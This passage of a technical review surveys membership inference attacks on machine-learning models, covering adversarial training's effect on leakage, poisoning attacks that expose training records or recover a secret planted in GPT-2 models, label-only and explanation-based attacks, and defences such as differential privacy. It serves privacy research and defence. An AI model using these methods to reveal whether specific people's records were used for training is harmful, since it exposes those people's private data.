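| Fashion-MNIST, IBP | 89.9% / 86.3% | 82.6% / 78.4% | 52.7% | 0.05 |
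| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100% / 95.0% | 0% / 0% | 57.4% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 100% / 87.3% | 96.1% / 46.6% | 75.7% | 0.51 |

The largest increases in advantage were 4.5 times on Yale Face with IBP, and 2 times on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. On Yale Face, attack accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, a less dramatic change than the 4.5-fold increase in advantage. Song and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the records under attack, so the figures are upper limits for these attacks. An attacker could, however, estimate a good threshold from shadow models.

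The robust generalization gap accounts for most of this leakage. A simpler attacker could ignore confidence and guess "member" whenever the model classifies the altered image correctly. This attacker's advantage equals the gap, which is the accuracy on altered training images minus the accuracy on altered test images. For PGD training, the gap is 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST, almost the whole of the advantage in the table. It explains less on Yale Face, where the gap is 0.21 and the real attack's advantage was 0.38.

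Membership leakage rose with the strength of the defence. On CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation budget from 2 to 8 brightness levels out of 255 increased the membership inference attack's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.7%. When Song and colleagues trained on altered versions of only half the images, the attack's accuracy was 67.2%. Leakage also increased on smartphone motion data, where PGD training roughly doubled the attack's advantage, from 0.11 to 0.20.

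### Robust models that leak less

Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase leakage, but their results are mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the three certified models were 50% to 53% accurate, compared with 57% for the ordinary model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, still describes both certified and empirical defences as weakening privacy.

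Song and colleagues' explanation is that the certified networks had too little capacity to fit their training data, and so could not single out the training records. To test this, they trained a smaller network on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, few enough for a certified defence to fit. The attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% for the ordinary model to 78.5% at a budget of 0.75 brightness levels. It fell to 72.7% at 1.5 levels, where the network no longer fitted even this small set well. The certified defences did not scale to the study's full CIFAR-10 network.

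A model can also become more robust while leaking less. Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network's internal scores for altered and unaltered images follow similar distributions. On Yale Face, adding this penalty to PGD training raised accuracy on altered test images from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the membership attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, though accuracy on unaltered test images also fell by four points. This is fairly strong evidence that the leakage comes from robustness that fails to generalize rather than from robustness itself. However, the penalty did not remove the leakage. The attacker's advantage against the Yale Face model was still more than twice that against the ordinary model. Song and colleagues leave open whether a future defence could avoid the conflict between robustness and privacy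 altogether.

### What more training data changes

If poor generalization is the cause, more data ought to help. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, worked this out exactly for a very simple problem. There are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and each of $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier is linear, with weights between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, and the loss is the negative of the label times the score. Hayes measures leakage by the loss gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. With $n$ training records, ordinary training gives

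$$r_{\text{std}}(n) = d\gamma\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n\pi}}\; e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

and adversarial training gives

$$r_{\text{rob}}(n) = d\gamma\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n\pi}} \left( e^{-n(\epsilon+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-n(\epsilon-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2} \right).$$

Both gaps go to zero as $n$ grows, but the robust model's gap can shrink much more slowly. With $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 and the budget set to 0.5, the gap per feature with two records is 0.21 for ordinary training and 0.29 for adversarial training. With ten records, the gaps are 0.0017 and 0.071, so the robust model's gap has gone from 1.4 times the ordinary model's to 42 times. This happens because the budget removes half the distance between the class mean and zero, which keeps the robust weights sensitive to the particular sample at larger $n$.

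The robust formula seems to be wrong whenever a feature's sample mean is smaller than the budget. An attacker can then more than cancel the feature, so any non-zero weight increases the worst-case loss and the best weight is zero. Hayes's solution instead gives the feature the largest possible weight, with the wrong sign. Using zero halves the gap at ten records to 0.036, which is still 21 times the ordinary gap, so the conclusion for small budgets holds.

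The correction matters more for large budgets. Hayes proves that at $\epsilon = 2\mu$ the robust model always has the smaller gap, and takes this as evidence that robustness need not reduce privacy. With the corrected weights the gap is still smaller, but once there are more than a few records, nearly all the weights are zero, so the model leaks little because it has learned almost nothing. Hayes acknowledges the related problem that alterations this large actually turn one class into the other.

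The experiments on real images fit the small-budget theory. Hayes trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes with a budget of 8 brightness levels. With 200 to 500 images, the robust networks leaked less than the ordinary ones, because ordinary networks overfit badly on so little data. As the training set grew, membership accuracy fell for both, but it fell faster for the ordinary networks, so the robust networks came to leak more than the ordinary ones. A provider who collects more data should therefore expect less leakage overall, but the extra leakage from robust training may not shrink.

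### Tests with stronger attacks

Song et al. and Hayes used average accuracy and a single threshold, both of which hide how confidently an attacker can identify particular people. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini et al. uses shadow models to compare the model's confidence record by record. Huang et al. later made the same kind of comparison with explanations. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of test loss to training loss, so the link between generalization and leakage extends to this attack.

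*DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) ran LiRA on adversarially trained networks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 20.3% of CIFAR-10 members after PGD training and 12.1% after TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it identified 67.2% and 52.6%, respectively. The comparison did not include a normally trained network. The closest substitute is *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), where the same attack at the same false-positive rate identified 7% of members in undefended networks on CIFAR-10 and 22% on CIFAR-100. The roughly threefold differences for PGD suggest that adversarial training still increases leakage under LiRA, but they don't establish by how much, because the two studies used different architectures and training-set sizes.

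*DeMem* also proposes a defence, which adds the variance of the losses within each training batch to the quantity being minimised. This is meant to stop the network from treating a few difficult records very differently from the rest, since it tends to memorize those. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the share of members found fell from 20.3% to 12.4%, while accuracy on altered images fell only from 36.0% to 35.0%. On CIFAR-100, the defence gave little protection, as the share fell only from 67.2% to 64.7%. Robust models may be more exposed to other privacy attacks too, as Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) report for image reconstruction in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

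### Making someone else's record stand out

Adversarial training increases a record's influence as a side effect, but an attacker who can contribute training data can increase it deliberately by poisoning the data with records chosen to change what the model learns. In *Truth Serum*, the attacker adds these records once, before training, and can only query the model afterwards. The attacker knows the target's record and wants to find out whether someone else put it in the training set.

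Adding many correct copies of the record would not help the attacker, who needs the original's presence to change the model's output. With the copies in the training data, the model would be confident about the record whether or not the original was there.

Tramèr and colleagues show how poisoning can reveal membership perfectly when a classifier takes a majority vote among the nearest training records. Suppose a lender compares each applicant with the three most similar past customers, and an attacker wants to know whether Anna, who repaid her loan, is among those customers. The attacker adds three records to the training data: an exact copy of Anna's record marked "repaid", another marked "defaulted", and a near-copy also marked "defaulted". If Anna's own record is present, the three nearest records are hers and the two exact copies, so "repaid" wins by two votes to one. If it is absent,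 the near-copy takes third place and "defaulted" wins. A single query therefore reveals whether Anna's record is in the data, provided no other customer is closer to her than the near-copy.

Neural networks have no such exact tie to break, so the attacker instead adds several copies of the target image, all with the same wrong label. The network learns to associate the image with that label. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training data, it now looks like a mislabelled outlier, which the network must fit as an exception. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned networks' confidence in the right label was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was a member of the training data and between 99.98% and 100% when it was not. With 16 poisoned copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the picture was a member and between 0% and 2.4% when it was not, so any value above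 2.4% now indicated a member.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 250 random images at a time, training 128 networks on random halves of each dataset. The attacker used LiRA and poisoned the shadow models in the same way as the target model. Eight poisoned copies of a target image, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of CIFAR-10 members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 7% to 59%. On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 22% to 69%. An attacker trying to find half the CIFAR-10 members would wrongly label 24% of non-members as members without poisoning, but only 0.05% with it. Poisoning for all 250 targets at once lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%, but an attack on 50 targets worked about as well, so the result did not depend on the combined effect of poisoning all 250.

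This attack does the most harm to people who seem safe already and so gain least from ordinary privacy defences. Among the 5% of images that were originally hardest to attack, four poisoned copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. There was less room for an increase among the most exposed 5%, where LiRA found 73% of members without poisoning. The attack also needed less computation. With 16 copies of each target, confidence in different images fell into a similar range, so a single threshold without any shadow models found 43% of members, compared with 0.1% before poisoning.

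Adding copies of the target with several different wrong labels made the attack less effective than no poisoning, because the network learned to spread its confidence over many classes and training on the original barely changed that. The copies didn't have to be exact, since using only a similar-looking image reduced the share of members found by a factor of less than 1.6.

### Poisoning half the data, attributes and text

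An attacker who controls much more of the data does not need to choose a target. Tramèr and colleagues considered two parties, such as two hospitals, that train a model together using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that keeps each party's data hidden from the other. One party gives all its images the same label. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of the other party's training records correctly identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 9% to 16%. The cryptography still hides the inputs during training, but it does not limit what the trained model reveals about them.

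Poisoning can also expose the contents of a record. Tramèr and colleagues tried to infer people's recorded gender in the Adult census data from the rest of their record. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an earlier attack identified 1% of the women, while theirs, with 16 mislabelled copies, identified 30%. The earlier attack, which used no poisoning, did worse than predicting gender from general patterns in the population, so the model added little to what an attacker could guess until poisoning made it expose individuals.

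For text, they planted a random six-digit number in the training data of small GPT-2 language models and tried to recover it by ranking all one million possibilities. With 64 poisoned passages, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. This attack makes the strong assumption that the attacker also chose the text just before the secret. When the attacker only knew that text and poisoned the data with copies of it followed by zeros, the average gain was 1.8 bits, equivalent to cutting the guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

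### Limiting the influence of poisoned records

Since the attack depends on turning a record into an influential outlier, one defence is to limit how much any record's loss can affect training. With a moderate limit, a single poisoned copy still helped the attacker, but further copies made the attack less successful at low false-positive rates. Ordinary membership inference still worked well, as did the attack by the party that controlled half the data. A much stricter limit brought ordinary membership inference close to guessing but also lowered test accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee because its limit on each record's influence holds for every dataset, including poisoned ones.

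*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) repeated the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with eight copies per image and got a similar result. The share of members found rose from 8.2% to 52.4%. The paper's own defence, HAMP, reduced that share to 0.34% by training the model to make less confident predictions. However, this figure comes from HAMP's developers, and an attacker who adapted to HAMP might do better.

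The attacker also risks detection, because the same mislabelled image repeated eight times is easy to spot. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to disguise their poison. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) argues that people who curate fine-tuning data would probably remove mislabelled records, so it poisons the pretrained model instead. A developer who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on private records can inspect every record without finding anything wrong.

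## Distance to the decision boundary as a sign of membership

A provider worried about membership inference could return only the decision, without a confidence score. That removes the number most membership attacks rely on, but an attacker can use the record's distance from the decision boundary instead. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that confidence and distance are interchangeable in logistic regression. The refused applicant's probability of 0.993, for example, corresponds to a distance of 1. They expected something similar in deep networks, with members lying farther from the boundary because training pushes the boundary away from the training records.

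### Measuring the distance from labels alone

An attacker who sees only the model's labels can measure the distance by running an evasion attack on the record. HopSkipJump, the algorithm in this study, starts from a random input that the model puts in a different class and moves along the decision boundary towards the record. The size of the perturbation left at the end is the membership score, and misclassified records get a distance of zero. The attacker tunes a threshold on a shadow model and labels records with a larger distance as members. A simpler version for tabular data adds random noise to the record many times, or flips binary features at random, and counts how often the label stays the same.

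The baseline for these attacks is the gap attack, which labels every correctly classified record a member. Its name comes from its accuracy, which is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. On a CIFAR-100 network trained on 30,000 images, the gap attack was 83.5% accurate, an attack using the full confidence scores 88.1%, and the distance attack 88.0%. Hiding the scores therefore gave almost no protection. But the distance attack was less than five points more accurate than the gap attack, which needs only a single label per record, because the network had overfitted so badly that the gap attack already worked well.

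The distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record on CIFAR-10 to match the best confidence attack, which cost roughly 25 cents. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would help, since an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. However, they measured average accuracy, and *OSLO* (2024) argues that such label-only attacks are poor at identifying members at low false-positive rates.

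Distance is a much weaker signal in some networks. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, tested an existing distance attack on a CIFAR-10 network and got an AUC of only 0.54. Their own attack follows the straight line from the record $x$ to its adversarial example $x + \delta$ and adds up every change in the model's highest class score along the way:

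$$L = \int_0^1 |\gamma'(t)|\,dt, \qquad \gamma(t) = \text{highest class score at } x + t\delta.$$

The idea is that a model's confidence peaks locally around its training records, so the score has farther to fall. This raised the AUC to 0.59. If the score only falls along the line, $L$ is the confidence at the start minus the confidence at the end, regardless of the distance between the two points. The improvement may therefore come mostly from using confidence again, which a label-only attacker cannot see.

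### Reading the distance from a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation gives the attacker a point on the other side of the decision boundary, so the attacker doesn't have to search for one. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) gave their attacker one refused record and one counterfactual, with no true label and no further queries. In the simple attack, the attacker guesses "member" if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. In a likelihood-ratio version, the attacker uses shadow models to check whether that distance is unusual for a model not trained on the record.

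The experiments used the Adult dataset, hospital records of diabetic patients, and HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit lines. The counterfactuals came from Wachter's method, Growing Spheres, and CCHVAE. Growing Spheres samples at random in increasingly large regions around the record, while CCHVAE searches the internal representation of a generative model so that its counterfactuals look realistic.

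| Dataset and generator | AUC, threshold | AUC, likelihood ratio | Members found at 1% false positives, threshold | Members found at 1% false positives, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, Wachter | 0.589 | 0.583 | 1.55% | 1.35% |
| HELOC, Growing Spheres | 0.541 | 0.503 | 1.76% | 3.72% |
| HELOC, CCHVAE | 0.487 | 0.679 | 0.16% | 5.13% |
| Adult, Wachter | 0.497 | 0.499 | 1.21% | 1.58% |
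| Adult, Growing Spheres | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.97% | 0.95% |
| Adult, CCHVAE | 0.501 | 0.507 | 1.57% | 1.34% |
| Diabetes, Wachter | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.93% | 1.13% |
| Diabetes, Growing Spheres | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.83% | 1.59% |

Pawelczyk and colleagues got the strongest result, an AUC of 0.679 with 5.13% of members found, on HELOC with CCHVAE, but only after reversing the rule so that a short distance indicated a member. Most of the Adult and Diabetes results are close to guessing, and CCHVAE found no counterfactuals for the Diabetes data.

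Too little overfitting cannot explain those failures. The Diabetes network was 91% accurate on its training data and 53% on new data, so a gap attacker who knew the true labels would be right about 69% of the time. The best distance attack was right 51% of the time, probably because this attacker cannot tell whether a refusal was correct. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the distance of misclassified records to zero, which keeps the model's confident mistakes from being classed as members. An attacker without the true labels would mistake those records for members, as would one using the gradient-variance attack.

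Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The search may miss the nearest counterfactual in a neural network, and all three datasets have fewer than 50 features. They tested the second reason on synthetic data with 5,000 training records. In logistic regression, the distances of members and non-members differed more as the number of features rose from 100 to 7,000. In neural networks, making the model larger helped the attack with 150 features but not with 50.

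### One explanation per record

Hamdache and colleagues extend the idea to LIME, whose linear approximation has a boundary of its own. If $e$ is the list of LIME coefficients for the predicted class, $b$ the intercept and $\phi(x)$ the record after LIME has rescaled its features, the estimated distance is

$$d = \frac{|e \cdot \phi(x) + b - 0.5|}{\|e\|}.$$

For example, if the approximation gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is (0.9 − 0.5)/√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from the probability places the boundary where the predicted class becomes less likely than all the others combined. With 100 classes, this is only a rough guide, because the predicted class may have a probability well below 0.5.

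The expression $e \cdot \phi(x) + b$ is LIME's estimate of the model's confidence, so the explanation lets an attacker approximate the score that the provider withheld. This may be why the attack works when the earlier one by Shokri and colleagues, which used only the variance of LIME's coefficients, did no better than guessing.

For counterfactuals, the attack, XposedMIA, measures how far the counterfactual is from the original. In both cases the attacker first needs some records whose membership is already known, perhaps from a leak or from having contributed to the training data. They request an explanation for each of these records and choose whether to treat long or short distances as a sign of membership, depending on which rule is more accurate on them. They then set the threshold so that the rule is about equally accurate for members and non-members. Testing each new record then takes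 one query.

The tests covered four tabular datasets (Purchase, Texas, Location and Adult) and two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Location has 446 features and 5,010 records. The table compares three of the tabular results with the random-noise attack on the same datasets. NICE, a third counterfactual method, starts from a nearby record with a different prediction and copies some of its values.

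| Attack | Queries per record | Purchase | Location | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues, gap attack | 1 label | 67.1% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues, random noise | 10,000 labels | 87.4% | 89.2% | 80.3% |
| Hamdache and colleagues, gap attack | 1 label | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| Hamdache and colleagues, LIME | 1 explanation | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
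| Hamdache and colleagues, NICE | 1 explanation | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Hamdache and colleagues, Wachter | 1 explanation | 92.1% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Hamdache and colleagues, Growing Spheres | 1 explanation | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |

The two groups attacked different networks, so each attack is best compared with the gap attack from its own study. On Purchase, Growing Spheres beat its study's gap attack by 26 points, and the noise attack beat its own study's by 20. On Texas, LIME and NICE did worse than the gap attack, though the gap attacker has to know the true label. On Adult, all three counterfactual methods scored between 49% and 51%. Adult has only 14 features, which fits the finding that distance works better with many features, and its model also barely overfit. On images, the SEDC method scored 72.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.5% on CIFAR-100, and the DiVE method scored 84.3% and 75.3%.

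The 95% figure is an average over equal numbers of members and non-members, and Hamdache and colleagues give no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. Their threshold wrongly flags roughly 5% of non-members in that experiment. If an attacker had 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 were members, the attack would flag about 95 members and 495 non-members, so only about one in six flagged candidates would be a member. A stricter threshold might do much better, but we can't tell from the AUC of 0.976 how many members it would find.

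Hamdache and colleagues say their attack can be calibrated with as few as 30 labelled records, and they list 30 calibration queries when comparing it with other attacks. However, their tabular results used 270 or 300 records from each group, or about 600 in total. A separate test suggests that using fewer records makes little difference. With 30 records from each group, the attack on Wachter's counterfactuals for Purchase was 92.8% accurate, compared with 92.1% in the full run. The attacker must still know 30 actual members of the target's training data, whereas training shadow models requires more data but no confirmed members.

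The attacker sends fewer queries, but much of the work has only moved to the provider. LIME evaluates 5,000 altered copies of each record to produce one explanation, twice as many as the boundary search needed. A rate limiter that counts requests counts this as one. Newer label-only attacks also need fewer queries per record, but they take more preparation. Hamdache and colleagues cite one that needs at most 30 labels per record but trains 256 shadow models. The *OSLO* attack needs a single label per record, but it first trains substitute models on 25,000 other records.

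None of this isolates how much the explanation adds. The closest figure comes from a shadow-model attack on medical brain-wave data by Fatima Ezzeddine and colleagues. According to Hamdache and colleagues, adding counterfactuals raised the attack's success rate from about 58% to 77%.

### Whether members lie nearer or farther

Members are usually assumed to lie farther from the decision boundary than non-members. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) hypothesises that the most revealing records lie close to the boundary. These claims can both be true, because the first is about the average difference between members and non-members, while the second is about how much training changes the model's treatment of a particular record.

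Suppose an ordinary applicant's record would be at distance 2.0 from the decision boundary if the model had trained without it and 2.1 if the model had trained on it. For an applicant with a very unusual history, the distances are 0.1 and 0.6. Both records are farther from the boundary when they are members, but a single threshold at 1 labels the ordinary applicant a member in both cases and the unusual one a non-member in both, even though training on the unusual record changes its distance five times as much. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which introduced LiRA, makes the same argument about loss, which is why LiRA compares the losses on each record from models trained with and without it.

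The boundary hypothesis, that the attack works best on records near the decision boundary, follows from that comparison. Models classify easy records confidently whether or not they trained on them, so confidence is weak evidence of membership. A model that has not seen a record near the boundary would not be expected to classify it confidently, so any confidence in the target model is more likely to come from memorization. This remains a hypothesis, and it doesn't imply that members are generally nearer to the boundary than non-members.

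*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reconciles the two most directly. It acknowledges that many members lie closer to the boundary than some non-members, because records differ so much, and proposes subtracting the average distance of slightly shifted copies of a record from the record's own distance. That average estimates what the record's distance would have been if the model had not been trained on it. A non-member far from the boundary usually has neighbours that are also far from it, so its relative distance is small.

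Some counterfactual methods reverse the sign, and differences between records do not explain why. Hamdache and colleagues list the calibrated rules for nine tabular and four image experiments with counterfactuals. Members were farther away in all the tabular experiments and in both image experiments with SEDC. They were nearer only with DiVE, which, like CCHVAE, uses a generative model to build its counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the outputs of such models tend to resemble the records they were trained on, and that this can outweigh the effect of the boundary moving away.

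The setup of the DiVE experiment supports that explanation. Hamdache and colleagues trained its generator on the classifier's own training images, and on CIFAR-100 these included every member under attack. A generator usually reproduces images it was trained on more accurately than new ones, so a member's counterfactual would look more like the original even if the classifier had memorized nothing. The attack may therefore be detecting membership in the generator's training data. Training the generator on separate images would test this, but neither study did so.

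An attacker who guesses the wrong direction does worse than chance. On HELOC with CCHVAE, the usual rule would have given an AUC of 0.321 instead of 0.679. Calibration avoids this if there are enough records whose membership is known, but with only two, XposedMIA used the wrong direction for LIME on Purchase.

### Defences and their cost to the user

Altering the confidence scores does not stop an attacker who measures distance. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested MemGuard, which changes the scores but never the label. On the Purchase dataset, it reduced the confidence attack's accuracy from 86.1% to 50%, while the noise attack's stayed at 87.4%. Training on shifted copies of images reduced overfitting and weakened the boundary attack. However, it helped attackers who also submitted shifted copies, because the model had learned those copies.

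Only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced leakage, including for unusual records, and both lowered test accuracy considerably. Accuracy fell much less when the network first learned from public images and then used differential privacy only for the private ones.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove what differential privacy would guarantee for counterfactuals. Its strictness depends on a parameter also written $\epsilon$, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget; smaller values protect more. Their theorem limits balanced accuracy, the average of the attack's accuracy on members and on non-members, to

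$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-\epsilon}).$$

This bound is 82% at $\epsilon = 1$, which is not very reassuring. But the proof also shows that the true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, so an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate would identify at most 2.7% of members. The guarantee applies only if every step in producing the counterfactuals is differentially private. It would not hold if a provider trained the classifier with differential privacy but fitted the generator to the raw records.

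Hamdache and colleagues tested no defences. For LIME, a provider could start by withholding the intercept, which is needed to calculate the distance but not to show a customer which features mattered. Counterfactuals are harder to protect because the distance is part of the advice. If the lender rounded the refused applicant's changes up to whole units, it would ask for one unit less debt and one fewer late payment, when reductions of 0.6 and 0.8 would have been enough. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training could also make recourse harder by moving the boundary, though they did not measure this.

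Rounding may not protect the customer much. One SEDC attack on CIFAR-10 used only the number of image segments that the method had to blur to change the prediction. Guessing "member" whenever that number exceeded two was right 72% of the time.

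## Membership tests that perturb the features an explanation ranks highest

An attacker can also use an explanation to choose which parts of a record to alter. The membership attack on image classifiers in *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes pixels in the order in which the explanation ranks them and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. The attack connects explainability, robustness and privacy, because the explanation selects the pixels and the model's robustness to losing them reveals whether the image was in its training data.

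### Removing pixels in order of importance

The target service returns confidence scores and attribution maps. The attacker has images from the same distribution as the target's training data, trains a shadow model on half of them and keeps the other half as known non-members. For each image, the attacker obtains an attribution map and removes pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. After each removal, they query the model again and record the fall in confidence,

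$$d_p = c(x) - c(x_p),$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $x_p$ is the image without $p$ per cent of its pixels.

Suppose a model is 99% confident about two photographs of cats, only one of which was in its training data. An attacker who looked only at the loss on these photographs could not tell them apart. When the attacker removes the tenth of the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, the model's confidence falls by 39 percentage points, to 60%, for the member and by 24 points, to 75%, for the non-member.

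Liu and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, because blacking out the pixels would produce pictures unlike any in the training data, and confidence might fall for that reason alone. They also give lower priority to pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, since scattered changes can act like adversarial noise.

Many of the recorded falls are still too noisy to help. The attacker keeps only the removal levels at which the shadow model's members and non-members differ most clearly, using a statistical test that divides the difference between the two average falls by its standard error. The attacker trains a small neural network to recognise members from those falls, the loss and the image's class, then takes the same measurements from the target and gives them to the network.

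### Why members lose confidence faster

Liu and colleagues suggest that a network relies more heavily on a few key features when it classifies images it trained on. In their tests, perturbing those features reduced the network's confidence faster for members than for non-members, even among images with a loss below 0.01 (confidence above 99%). A classifier trained only on Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the important regions of an image, did no better than chance at identifying members on any of the four datasets.

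The distance attacks and *OSLO* rely on the opposite effect, that members resist adversarial perturbations better than non-members. An adversarial perturbation is small, so the picture stays close to the training record, where training has made the output stable. Removing a tenth or more of the most important pixels changes the picture much more and may remove the details that the network memorized. This would explain both results, although Liu and colleagues did not measure the two effects on the same records.

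### How many members the attack finds

On CIFAR-100, the attack identified 4.3% to 5.2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, depending on which of seven explanation methods the service used. The AUC was between 0.932 and 0.940. The test had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, so the attacker would correctly identify 430 to 520 members and mistake 10 non-members for members.

Oksuz and colleagues give lower figures as representative, with the attack finding 2.2% to 3.7% of members and reaching an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931. These figures come from a variant in which the attacker takes the explanations from the shadow model instead of the target. Even at 2.2%, the attacker would make 22 correct accusations for every false one.

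The new attack's average accuracy is less impressive, at 78% to 86%. The target network classified all its training images correctly but only 45% of new ones, so the gap attack would be about 77% accurate. The new attack's main advantage is that it can identify some members with much more confidence.

The attack still worked when the target and shadow models were trained on different datasets. It found 1.0% of members when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow model on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object, compared with 1.2% when both were trained on CIFAR-10.

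### How much the explanation contributes

Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without using explanations. They divided each image into segments of similar colour and texture, removed a chosen share of the segments, and otherwise followed the same procedure. The table compares the results on CIFAR-100.

| What the attacker uses | Members found at 0.1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only, standard shadow-model attack | 0.5% | 0.718 |
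| The same attack with extra queries on transformed copies | 1.1% | 0.853 |
| Pixel removal in random order | 3.4% | 0.918 |
| Removal of image segments, no explanation | 3.9% | 0.935 |
| Pixel removal guided by the shadow model's explanation | 2.2–3.7% | 0.915–0.931 |
| Pixel removal guided by the target's explanation | 4.3–5.2% | 0.932–0.940 |

Most of the improvement comes from perturbing the image and querying the model many times. The target's explanation adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to the share of members found and hardly changes the AUC. The gain in members found is uncertain because the threshold depends on only 10 non-members. The shadow model's explanations did worse than no explanation, so comparing the target's explanations with them overstates what an explanation adds.

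Explanations helped the attack more on other datasets. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the attack found 0.5% of members without an explanation and 1.8% to 2.2% with one. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 0.6% to between 1.0% and 1.3%. The traffic-sign results are too uncertain to interpret because that test had only 1,500 non-members, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows only one or two false positives.

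The attack's measurements can also strengthen other attacks. Adding them to LiRA on CIFAR-10 raised the share of members found from 1.1% to 2.6% when the attacker had 16 shadow models, but only from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. These comparisons add both the explanation and extra queries, so they do not measure marginal leakage, which is what the explanation alone contributes.

Withholding explanations would not stop the attack either. LIME and SHAP can work from predictions alone, so anyone who can query the model for confidence scores can compute these explanations themselves. Publishing them only saves the attacker queries. However, an attacker without access to the model's parameters would have to approximate gradient-based maps.

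### Defences that alter scores or add noise in training

MemGuard, a defence that alters the model's scores, did not stop this attack, just as it had failed against the label-only attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with four explanation methods, their attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. At the strict false-positive rate, the attack identified 2.3% to 2.6% of members, about half as many as without the defence.

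They say MemGuard fails because it leaves the attribution maps unprotected. This can't be the whole reason, since the attack works almost as well on CIFAR-100 without a map. A more important reason is probably that MemGuard designs its noise to mislead a classifier that reads one set of scores, whereas this attacker collects scores for many altered versions of the image.

With the privacy parameter set to 200,000, differential privacy limited the attack to finding 0.2% of members, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on new images by 11 percentage points. A parameter that large gives no meaningful formal guarantee, so the protection came from the practical effect of the noise. The explanations also got worse. Grad-CAM maps from the private network were no better at locating important pixels than an edge-detection filter that ignores the model.

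### Attacking with labels only

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that needs neither confidence scores nor explanations, both of which a provider could withhold. The attacker sees only labels and can send at most 500 queries. The attacker estimates which features matter and uses that ranking to choose altered versions of the record. The consistency of the model's labels across those versions approximates the hidden confidence score.

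Ma and colleagues classify only "forgettable" records, which they expect to be especially vulnerable, and accept low coverage in return for high precision. Suppose an attacker starts with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and selects 300 of each. If the attack then flags 30% of the selected members and 1% of the selected non-members, it correctly identifies 90 members and wrongly flags 3 non-members. Those 90 are 30% of the selected members but only 0.9% of all members. Both figures matter, because low coverage does not protect the 90 people identified. Oksuz and colleagues add that a study of this kind should show that a real attacker would have the information needed to make the selection.

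### Training members and non-members to respond alike

Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, propose a defence aimed directly at this signal. During training, TIER ranks each image's pixels by the size of the model's own gradient and masks the top 5%, 10% and 20%. It then adds two penalties to the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{var}).$$

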